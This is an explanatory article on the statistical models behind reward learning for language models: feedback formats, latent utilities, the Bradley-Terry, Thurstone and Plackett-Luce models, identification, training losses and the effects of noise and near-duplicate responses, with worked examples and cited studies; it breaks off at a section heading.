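# Statistical models for pairwise, ranked, graded and rated feedback in reward learning

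## From human judgements to a reward: formats, noise and scale

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a single number, the reward, to a prompt and response. The reward should be higher for responses that people would judge better. Developers of language models need such a function because much of what they want, such as a helpful tone or an engaging story, can't be specified by a formula or checked against an answer key, while people can judge examples of it fairly easily. The reward model generalises from a limited set of human judgements to responses that nobody has judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. Developers can also use the reward to select the best of several outputs.

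Most reward models are adapted language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that the developer usually takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final output layer with a component that outputs one number. Training then changes the parameters until the rewards fit the human judgements. The measure of fit depends on a statistical model of how people judge, because people compare responses or rate them, say, four out of five, rather than report rewards, and they do not always give the same answer twice.

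The main models of this kind predate AI training by decades. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published one in 1927 for comparing things like weights and handwriting. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the form now most common in reward modelling in 1952, and Duncan Luce built a general theory of choice around it in 1959. For ordered answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", reward modellers draw on work Peter McCullagh published in 1980.

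### Four formats for a judgement

Suppose there are three responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Response A says to blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water with detergent and then wash it, and warns that a tumble dryer will set any stain that remains. Response B gives the same steps without the warning. Response C only advises washing the shirt soon. One person might judge them as follows.

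| Format | Question to the person | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of A and B is better? | A |
| Ranking | What is the order of A, B and C, best first? | A, B, C |
| Graded comparison | Which of the two is better, and by how much? | A is slightly better than B; A is much better than C |
| Rating | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | A: 5, B: 4, C: 2 |

A pairwise choice records only the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, but the record doesn't show how strongly.

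Rankings yield more orderings per sitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise orderings, but these are far from independent, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate judgements.

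A graded comparison depends heavily on the options annotators are given. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered six, "much better", "better" and "slightly better" in each direction, plus a seventh for pairs in which neither response was valid. The scale had no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers, though other scales put a tie in the middle.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a typical wording for ratings, in which 1 means "very poor" (incorrect or unhelpful) and 5 means "excellent". Unlike a comparison, a rating conveys the general level of quality. A response can rank first among three even if all three are dreadful. But ratings are coarse. The annotators of HelpSteer2 also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and they still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5%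 of the pairs with equal ratings.

### Latent utility, noise and the link function

All four answers in the table could come from a latent utility, an unobserved number assumed to underlie a person's judgement of a response. The utility gap is the difference between the latent utilities of two responses to the same prompt. If A, B and C have latent utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the gap is 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C, and 2 for A against C. The reward model is trained to estimate these utilities from the text of the prompt and the responses.

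Human judgements are noisy. If people read off utilities without error, everyone would choose A over B every time, but the InstructGPT labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. This is the rate we would expect if each labeler picked the more popular response in every pair with a probability of about 0.84. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent. Pairs of similar outputs were especially hard to judge.

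A random utility model accounts for this by adding noise to each utility at the moment of judgement. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which the noise terms are independent and follow the same distribution. Write u(A) for the utility of A and e(A) for its noise on one occasion. The person chooses A over B when u(A) + e(A) is larger than u(B) + e(B), which is the same as saying that e(B) − e(A) is smaller than the utility gap. So the probability of the choice depends on the gap alone:

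P(A chosen over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

The curve F, called the link function, turns a utility gap into the probability of a judgement, and its shape comes from the distribution of the noise. It equals one half at a gap of zero and rises towards 1 as the gap widens. The two usual curves are the logistic and the normal. With the logistic curve, people choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time; with the standard normal curve, the figures are 84% and 98%.

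The same noisy utilities can also model answers in the other formats. A ranking gives their order. A graded comparison records which interval contains the noisy gap between two responses, with boundaries called cut-points separating grades such as "slightly better" and "better". A rating records which interval contains the noisy utility of one response. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) builds on this idea to combine thumbs-up ratings with pairwise choices, treating both as coarse ordinal readings of a single utility. The intervals can differ in width, which is why B and C can be two rating points apart in the table while A and B, with the same utility gap, are one apart.

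### Fitting by maximum likelihood

A model that assigns a probability to every possible judgement can be trained by maximum likelihood, a standard method. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability that the model, with those parameters, assigns to the judgements people actually made. Training looks for the parameters that maximise this probability.

Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 73 choose A. For a utility gap g, the likelihood is F(g)^73 (1 − F(g))^27, which is largest where F(g) = 0.73. The logistic curve gives an estimate of g = 0.99, close to the true value of 1 in the example, and the standard normal curve gives 0.61. The estimates differ because the two curves correspond to noise of different sizes, but both predict the same choices between A and B.

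In real datasets, each pair usually gets only one judgement or a handful. The reward model computes every reward from the text with one shared set of parameters, rather than a separate parameter for each response, so it pools what it learns across millions of words of loosely similar pairs. Developers train it to minimise the negative average log-probability of the observed judgements. With the logistic link, a choice of A over B adds 0.31 to the total before averaging if the model scores A one unit above B, and 1.31 if it scores A one unit below. Taking the logarithm before averaging matters because, as Lambert notes, maximising the average probability is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability.

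### What the numbers on a scale mean

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order counts, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. His example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale also has equal steps, so one can multiply all its values by a positive factor and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but cannot stretch one part of the scale more than another.

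Relabelling ordinal categories can change which response has the higher mean, even when the categories keep their order. Suppose three people rate one response 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 2 and 5. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. If we label the top category 7 instead of 5, the second response's mean rises to 3.33, above the first. The medians remain 3 and 2. Stevens did not want to ban means on ordinal data, because they often lead to useful results in practice, but he warned that they err to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal.

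Latent utilities raise a related problem, which statisticians call identification. A quantity is identified when each of its possible values would produce a different distribution of judgements. If several values would produce the same distribution, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when multiple reward functions fit even infinite data equally well.

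Pairwise choices identify utilities only up to an additive constant and, unless something fixes the size of the noise, a positive scale factor. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, raising them to 102, 101 and 100 leaves every gap the same, and so every choice probability. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 also leaves the probabilities the same if the size of the noise doubles too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves both results for normally distributed noise and notes that the Bradley-Terry model avoids the scale ambiguity by fixing the noise distribution in advance. The paper also shows that two absolute judgements per response, each about whether its utility exceeds a set threshold, are enough to identify both the average reward and the spread of the noise.

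Developers often just choose a value for the free constant. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted its rewards so that responses written by labelers scored 0 on average. But people normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant could differ from one prompt to the next without affecting any recorded choice. Only the reward model's shared parameters link the rewards for different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never one with the other, doesn't support the claim that a given poem has more utility than a given program.

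### Where the randomness comes from, and what fixes the unit

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) is the oldest source on randomness in human judgements and one of the clearest. Thurstone began with a single observer who compares the same two things many times and does not always give the same answer. He then extended the law to a group in which each person judges each pair once, and acknowledged that this required a further assumption. He thought the assumption safe provided the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of what it was judging.

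The 73 choices for A could mean that each of the 100 people would choose A about 73% of the time, or that 73 of them always want the warning about the dryer and 27 always find it patronising. With one judgement per person, the data look identical in both cases, and a model with a single utility per response treats the 27 other judgements as noise either way.

Developers also change the amount of noise in the data when they clean it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw graded comparisons had an agreement score of 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations for each task and dropped tasks where even those differed widely, which raised the score to 0.843. They also excluded from training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to no preference. This is sensible quality control, but it means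 that the training data contain less noise than the original judgements, and a link function fitted to them will give wider utility gaps.

When people only choose or rank responses, a reward gap of 1 means one unit of the assumed noise. Thurstone used the spread of judgements about one specimen as his unit and allowed other specimens to have different spreads. A model that assumes the same spread everywhere gives distorted gaps if some prompts are harder to judge. Doubling the noise on the wine-stain prompt would cut the choices for A over B from 73% to 62%, and a reward model with a fixed logistic link would estimate a gap of 0.5 instead of 1. The responses would stay in the same order, but training algorithms also use the size of the gap.

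Graded comparisons and ratings add a second possible unit of measurement, based on the words or numerals on the form. If a developer trains on ratings as ordinary numbers, one step on the form becomes the unit, whatever that step meant to the rater. Goldberger and Rudi point out that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. Words of degree have the same weakness. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 graded comparisons through two vendors, with identical answer options. In the three subsets from Scale AI, the labels cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. In the multilingual subset, from Translated, they cluster around no preference. The vendors may have trained their annotators to use the options differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses really were closer in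 quality, and the labels alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

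## Choices between two responses: the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both assume that people choose the response with the higher noisy utility. They differ only in the distribution of the noise, which is Gumbel in Bradley-Terry and normal in Thurstone. The two models predict similar choices but measure utility in different units. Most reward models use Bradley-Terry, largely because its formula is simpler.

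### Bradley-Terry from Gumbel noise

The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Hydrologists use it to model the highest river level in a year, because it approximates the distribution of the largest of many random quantities. Standard Gumbel noise falls below a value t with probability exp(−exp(−t)).

Let g be the utility gap u(A) − u(B), and suppose that the noise on A happens to equal t. The person then chooses A if the noise on B is below t + g, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + g))). To get the overall probability, we average this over all values of t, using the Gumbel density exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)) as the weight:

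P(A chosen over B) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t) (1 + exp(−g))) dt

Substituting s = exp(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−g))) over all positive s, so

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

This is the logistic curve. For the wine-stain responses A, B and C, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, it gives a probability of 0.731 that A is chosen over B, the same for B over C, and 0.881 for A over C.

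Bradley and Terry wrote their model with positive strengths instead of utilities. In this original form, the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). A response's strength is the exponential of its utility, so A, B and C have strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The ratio of two responses' strengths is the odds that the first beats the second. The odds for A over B and for B over C are both 2.72 to 1, and their product is the odds for A over C, 7.39 to 1. The choice rates for two of the pairs therefore determine the rate for the third, which can be compared with data to check the model.

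Some derivations skip the Gumbel distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, assumes directly that the difference between the two noisy scores is logistic with a scale of 1. This is enough for a single pair. But with three responses, A, B and C, the noise difference between A and C must equal the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that independent Gumbel noise on each response removes the problem, because the differences then share noise terms and are not independent. In their account, all the randomness comes from variation between annotators, each of whom has a fixed bias towards or against every response.

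### Normal noise and the difference in units

Thurstone's general law gives each response its own spread of noise and lets the noise on two responses be correlated. If they are independent, their difference is normal and its variance is the sum of the two variances. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the resulting formula, in which Φ is the standard normal curve and σ(A) and σ(B) are the standard deviations of the noise:

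P(A chosen over B) = Φ(g / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five versions of the law, assumes no correlation and the same σ for every response, so the denominator is σ√2. A common convention sets this denominator to 1. A gap of 1 then gives a probability of 0.841, and a gap of 2 gives 0.977. If σ is set to 1 instead, the same gaps give 0.760 and 0.921.

The logistic and normal figures differ for the same reason. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two standard Gumbel variables has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a utility gap of 1 is only 0.55 standard deviations of noise. Under the usual Case V convention, the same gap is a full standard deviation. Multiplying the gaps by 0.616 before applying the normal curve makes the two models agree at a gap of 1 and stay close for moderate gaps.

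| Utility gap | Bradley-Terry | Case V | Case V, rescaled by 0.616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.99997 | 0.993 |

The two models differ in the tails, where one response is much better than the other. At a gap of 6, Bradley-Terry predicts that about one person in 400 will choose the worse response, and the rescaled normal curve predicts about one in 9,000. Thurstone's model therefore gives a much lower probability to a careless click against an obviously better response, so such a click distorts its fit more. Sun and colleagues cite the literature on chess ratings for the view that the logistic curve fits better and is more convenient.

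The choice of curve usually has little effect on rankings. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, draws on a 1989 result by Li and Duan that using the wrong link function in a generalised linear model typically multiplies all the estimates by an unknown constant, which leaves their order intact. This is only a guide for reward models, because deep networks aren't linear models.

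Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat both models as members of one family, P = F(g/σ). Here F is any suitable symmetric curve, and σ is a noise level that the analyst must know in advance to fix the scale.

### The training loss and its gradient

Write r for the reward model's output and d for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Under Bradley-Terry, the model gives the observed choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and the negative logarithm of this probability is the pair's training loss:

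loss = log(1 + exp(−d))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as logistic regression on reward differences. The model predicts which of two responses wins from the difference between their rewards, whereas ordinary logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the features of one item.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward difference d is −(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the observed choice. Each training step pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected response's reward down with equal strength, proportional to 1 − p. This quantity is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.27 when the chosen response is one unit ahead, and 0.02 when it is four units ahead. If the chosen response is four units behind, it is 0.98. Pairs that the model orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training,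 while a mislabelled pair keeps a large effect for as long as the model scores the rejected response far higher.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on image-generating models that covers the same loss, shows how a single gradient step changes the gap between two rewards. If the rewards are independent parameters and the step size is 0.1, a gap of 0 becomes 0.1, because the preferred response's reward rises by 0.05 and the other's falls by 0.05.

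Training converges at the maximum of the likelihood, where the gradients from the individual comparisons cancel out. Butler and Whelan explain that every competitor's expected number of wins then equals its actual number. Suppose 100 people judge each pair in the example and choose A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times and A over C 88 times. A then has 161 wins, B has 100 and C has 39. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give expected totals of 161.2, 100 and 38.8, so they are almost exactly the fitted values.

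A reward model has no separate parameter for each response, so it cannot match every win count. If its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, minimizing the loss instead makes each feature's total over the chosen responses equal the expected total under the model's choice probabilities. Suppose one feature counts safety warnings, and the responses people chose contain 6,000 warnings in total. At the minimum of the loss, the expected total is also 6,000. This holds whether people chose these responses for the warnings or for something that tends to come with them, such as a more careful answer.

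### What the choices leave open

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change it. A prompt can have more than one such free constant. Shah and colleagues draw a graph with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that somebody compared. They require the graph to be connected, since otherwise the data cannot determine all the utilities relative to one another. Suppose a developer collects four responses to a prompt and asks people to compare A with B and D with E. No comparison links the two pairs, so each pair has its own free constant, and we cannot tell from the choices whether A is better than D. When each response appears in only one comparison, every pair in the dataset is disconnected from the others.

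The order in which responses appear can also make choices ambiguous. In taste tests, people may prefer a sample because they try it first. Butler and Whelan describe an extension of Bradley-Terry that multiplies the strength of the item in first position by a constant, which adds a constant to the utility gap. With a multiplier of 1.2, people choose the first of two equally good items 54.5% of the time. If annotators always see A before B, A's quality cannot be estimated separately from the advantage of its position. Showing the pair in both orders allows the two to be estimated separately.

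### When one response always wins

If all 100 people choose A over B, the likelihood is F(g)^100, which rises towards 1 as g increases but never reaches a maximum. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is therefore infinite under both the logistic and the normal curve.

Under gradient descent, the standard training method, the gap grows toward infinity slowly. If the two rewards are free parameters and the step size is 0.1, the fitted gap is about 5.3 after 1,000 steps, 7.6 after 10,000 and 9.9 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3. The size of the gap therefore depends more on when the developer stopped training than on anything about A and B.

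Estimates can be infinite even when people disagree about some pairs. Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 proof that finite estimates exist only if, however the competitors are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. If some people choose A over B and others B over A, but nobody ever chooses C, the estimated gap between A and B is finite while C's estimated utility falls without limit. Statisticians call the corresponding problem in logistic regression "separation".

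When each pair is judged only once, the data for every pair favours one response unanimously. The gaps between a reward model's rewards normally stay finite anyway, because the same parameters have to fit contrary judgements on similar pairs. However, a large enough network can learn to order nearly all its training pairs correctly, and it can then reduce the loss further just by scaling up its rewards.

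Wide gaps are hard to tell apart, even with many judgements. If 100 people compare A and B, the chance that they all choose A is 51% when the true gap is 5 and 91% when it is 7, so a unanimous vote would be unsurprising in either case. Shah and colleagues assume a known limit on the size of the utilities, and prove that the worst-case estimation error is infinite without one.

Developers can limit the gaps by stopping training early or by adding a penalty to the loss. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models generalise poorly mainly because the internal vectors from which they compute rewards vary too much in size. The paper adds a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero, which also restrains abnormally large values. This improved accuracy by over 5% compared with the plain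 loss on harder tasks in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Language models trained with the resulting rewards wrote responses that were 40% shorter and gained 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark.

### From 130 chatbots to one comparison per response

Bradley-Terry is easier to apply in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots. In the data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each appeared over 26,000 times on average. The model is used only to estimate one score for each of these chatbots, not to predict scores for chatbots that have never been compared.

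Reward modelling usually supplies one comparison for every two responses, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The number of random comparisons needed to estimate N separate scores grows at least as fast as N log N. Ignoring the constant factor, scoring the 130 chatbots takes about 630 comparisons, and 1.7 million are available. Scoring the 80,000 different responses in a dataset of 40,000 pairs takes about 900,000, over twenty times the number available. Even perfect scores for these responses would be of little use by themselves, because the reward model has to score new ones.

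A reward model must therefore generalise from features of the text. Statisticians faced the same problem in sport when they wanted to predict a new team's results from facts such as its funding. In 1973, Springall modelled each competitor's utility as a weighted sum of known features, which turns Bradley-Terry into logistic regression on the difference between the two competitors' features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The features may come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

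Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network's estimated reward gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows, provided that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and very lopsided comparisons are rare. But the guarantee is extremely weak at realistic sizes. The main factor in their error bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k + d)), where d is the length of the embedding and k depends on the smoothness of the reward and the rarity of lopsided comparisons. Their experiments use embeddings of 2,048 values from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. With k = 4, halving this factor would take 2^513 times as many comparisons. In practice, reward models learn from tens of thousands of pairs, presumably because good and bad responses already differ along a few directions in the embedding.

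The proof also shows why lopsided comparisons are restricted. The model recovers a gap from a probability, and the logistic curve is nearly flat at the ends. The same small error in the probability therefore causes about 30 times as much error in the gap when the true gap is 5 as when it is 1.

### Ordinary classifiers as an alternative

Sun and colleagues also question whether reward modelling needs Bradley-Terry. They assume that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and they propose a simpler method. It splits each pair, labels the chosen response "won" and the rejected one "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one response at a time. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning.

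The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a typical opponent. If A, B and C face each other equally often, A wins 80.6% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19.4%. The corresponding log-odds of 1.42, 0 and −1.42 are in the right order, but the gaps between neighbors are 1.42 instead of 1, and a different mix of opponents would change them. The method also removes the free constant, since a reward of zero now means an even chance of winning. This doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts, because when responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, half of them win however good or bad they are.

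Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 training runs. Six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each) wrote responses to prompts from Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless datasets. Existing reward models, which the paper calls golden, replaced human annotators. The runs covered six noise levels, four dataset sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs, three ways of choosing the pairs and five random seeds. They also covered three kinds of reward model: a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a similar network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. In the main test, each reward model picked the best of 500 new responses to a prompt, and the golden model scored that response.

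With 40,000 pairs, the share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' scores fell less as errors increased, and they moved ahead. In a separate comparison at one moderately high noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size. The InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate of 72.6% would correspond to about 16% wrong labels if we count the more popular response as the right one, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

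The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The probability that the golden model's label was right was the logistic function of a constant times the utility gap, and a lower constant meant more noise. A misspecified link function therefore can't explain why Bradley-Terry performed worse than the classifiers. The classifiers must have worked better with limited, noisy data, at least for picking one response out of 500. Because the simulated errors followed the logistic curve, the experiment doesn't show how either method handles human errors that depart from it.

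The reward models were also unusually small. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen et al., 2025) describes a network of this type with fewer than 0.6 million parameters, which trains on 10,000 examples in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Such networks matched or beat full language-model reward models when labels were scarce or poor. On the Helpful data, however, they did worse than reward models based on Gemma 2B, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels. The ranking of the two training methods could also change at larger scale.

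Other tests have given mixed results. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained full language models with 8 and 27 billion parameters on about 82,000 selected pairs, and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss consistently beat the alternatives they tried. Most of their labels came from AI models, and they filtered the data heavily. If few wrong labels remained, their result agrees with the 2024 experiment's results at low noise. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that another alternative, regression on ratings, did much better than Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2 responses.

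*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) keeps the reward gap d but replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one, in which the losses at d and −d add up to a constant K. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, the average loss on the noisy labels is (1 − 2ε) times the average loss on the clean labels, plus εK. The same reward model therefore minimises both as long as ε is below one half. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(d)), has this property. When a label contradicts a gap of four units, the gradient of the sigmoid loss with respect to d has a magnitude of about 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss.

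Symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid loss, discard the information that a divided vote contains about the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. If 73 people choose A over B and 27 choose B over A, the total sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the fitted gap is infinite. The logistic loss gives a gap of 0.99. Symmetric losses suit developers who need only the order of responses and expect many random labelling errors.

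### Comparing responses to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula can also be applied to responses to different prompts. An annotator could judge whether the advice on wine stains answers its question better than a given poem fulfils a request for a poem. Enough comparisons across prompts would connect the comparison graph, leaving only one free constant for the whole dataset.

Sun and colleagues also argue that these cross-prompt comparisons produce more accurate labels. Two responses from one language model to one prompt tend to be similar in quality, and people make more mistakes on close pairs. If the utility gaps between such responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, annotators with standard logistic noise pick the better response 67.5% of the time. If average quality varies between prompts as much as individual responses vary within one, the variance of a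 cross-prompt gap is 2, and the figure rises to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that labels for cross-prompt pairs are at least as accurate on average under a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

In the experiments, cross-prompt pairs led to better reward models on both datasets, with all six base models and all three kinds of reward model. To find out why, the researchers had the golden model score ten responses to each prompt. When they built same-prompt pairs from the two middle-ranked responses, the reward models often did not improve on the base model, and cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary data collection produces many pairs that are too close to be informative. Pairs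 with very wide gaps are also limited, because comparing them gives little information about the size of the gap.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) examines methods for choosing which pairs to annotate, and reports that cross-prompt comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases. The improvement was especially noticeable for a method that selects pairs by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is.

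These comparisons may be much harder for human annotators than for a golden reward model, which gives every response a number and so can always compare a stain remedy with a poem. But if the golden model was trained only on same-prompt choices, as reward models usually are, its training data did not determine the constant added to all the scores for a given prompt, so its cross-prompt labels partly reflect arbitrary constants. People would need a shared idea of what makes one answer better than another when the tasks differ. If they lack one, the additional noise could cancel the benefit of the wider gaps.

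## Rankings of several responses: the Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best response on the list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. With two responses there is only one choice, and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. The Plackett-Luce model takes its name from Luce's theory of choice and Robin Plackett's 1975 paper on permutations.

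Unlike Bradley-Terry, the Plackett-Luce model assumes that people choose from long lists in the same way as from short ones, and that they rank responses from the top down.

### The probability of a ranking

At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses not yet ranked. The wine-stain responses A, B and C have strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. Once A is picked, B comes next with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

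Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the general formula for K responses. If u(1) is the utility of the response in first place, u(2) that of the response in second place, and so on, then

P(ranking) = ∏ exp(u(k)) / (exp(u(k)) + exp(u(k+1)) + … + exp(u(K)))

where the product runs over the places k from 1 to K. The last factor is always 1. The independent Gumbel noise behind Bradley-Terry leads to exactly this formula.

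The training loss is the negative logarithm of the product, so each choice adds a term. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and a person ranks them in that order. Gradient descent on the first term raises A's reward and lowers B's and C's, with gradients of size 0.335, 0.245 and 0.090 respectively. The second term raises B's reward and lowers C's, each with a gradient of size 0.269. The two gradients on B almost cancel, so the ranking mainly raises A's reward and lowers C's.

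### Luce's choice axiom

The odds of picking A over B are 7.39 to 2.72, whether or not C is on the list. Luce's choice axiom is the general rule that the odds between two items do not depend on what else is available. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, explain that the Plackett-Luce model follows from this axiom and the assumption that people rank items by repeatedly choosing the best of those that remain, without any reference to noise.

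The model is also internally consistent: the probabilities it gives for rankings of a long list determine the probabilities it gives for rankings of any subset. Three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C put A above B: A > B > C (0.486), A > C > B (0.179) and C > A > B (0.066). Their probabilities add up to 0.731, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for A against B alone. A developer can therefore fit one set of utilities to lists of different lengths.

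### Near-duplicates on the list

The axiom fails when some responses are nearly the same. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the list also contains a copy of B with one word changed. Plackett-Luce gives all three the same strength, so A comes first a third of the time. A person who sees the two versions of B as one option would put A first half the time. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet, where adding "feline" to a list of "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog".

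If a developer fits the model to this person's answers, the fitted utilities are wrong, and the direction of the error depends on how much of each ranking the developer uses. If the developer uses only the winners, the fitted gap is log 2, or 0.69, in A's favour, because A wins half the time and each copy of B wins a quarter of the time. If the developer uses full rankings and the person always ranks the copies next to each other, the fitted gap is 0.25 in B's favour. This is because whenever one copy wins, the other comes second, and the model counts this as a second defeat for A. Direct choices between A and B split evenly and give the correct gap of zero.

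Near-duplicates can also make the less popular kind of response look better. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people want one kind of message, 40% want another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the kind they want. When a list has two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose each popular message 30% of the time and the third message 40% of the time. The third message's fitted utility is therefore higher than that of either popular message by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

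The paper proves a general result for lists of responses sampled at random from a language model. With enough data, the less popular kind of response gets the higher reward if the share of people who want the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the mixed lists (those containing both kinds). If the model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, this threshold is 50% for pairs but 66% for lists of four. Pairs avoid the error because a mixed pair always contains one response of each kind. With longer lists, the error is more likely if the model already writes mostly what people want.

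Xu and colleagues also produced the error in a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 gave more information. They also had GPT-4 simulate the annotators, instructing it to favour an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. One training set had 800 pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. The other had 800 lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

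On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted the choice about 70% of the time. The one trained on lists of four did so less than half the time, because it usually scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher. The Plackett-Luce model predicts this error, since three similar answers that split 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The lists were deliberately built with this imbalance and the annotators chose only a winner, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen in practice, but not how often it does.

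To rule out such errors, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes the formal condition that adding a copy of an existing response must not change any part of the learned reward function. The equivalent condition in voting theory requires only that the winner stay the same. A simpler precaution is to remove near-duplicates before annotators see the list. This is worth doing when all the responses come from one language model, since they are often much alike.

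### Ranking from the top or from the bottom

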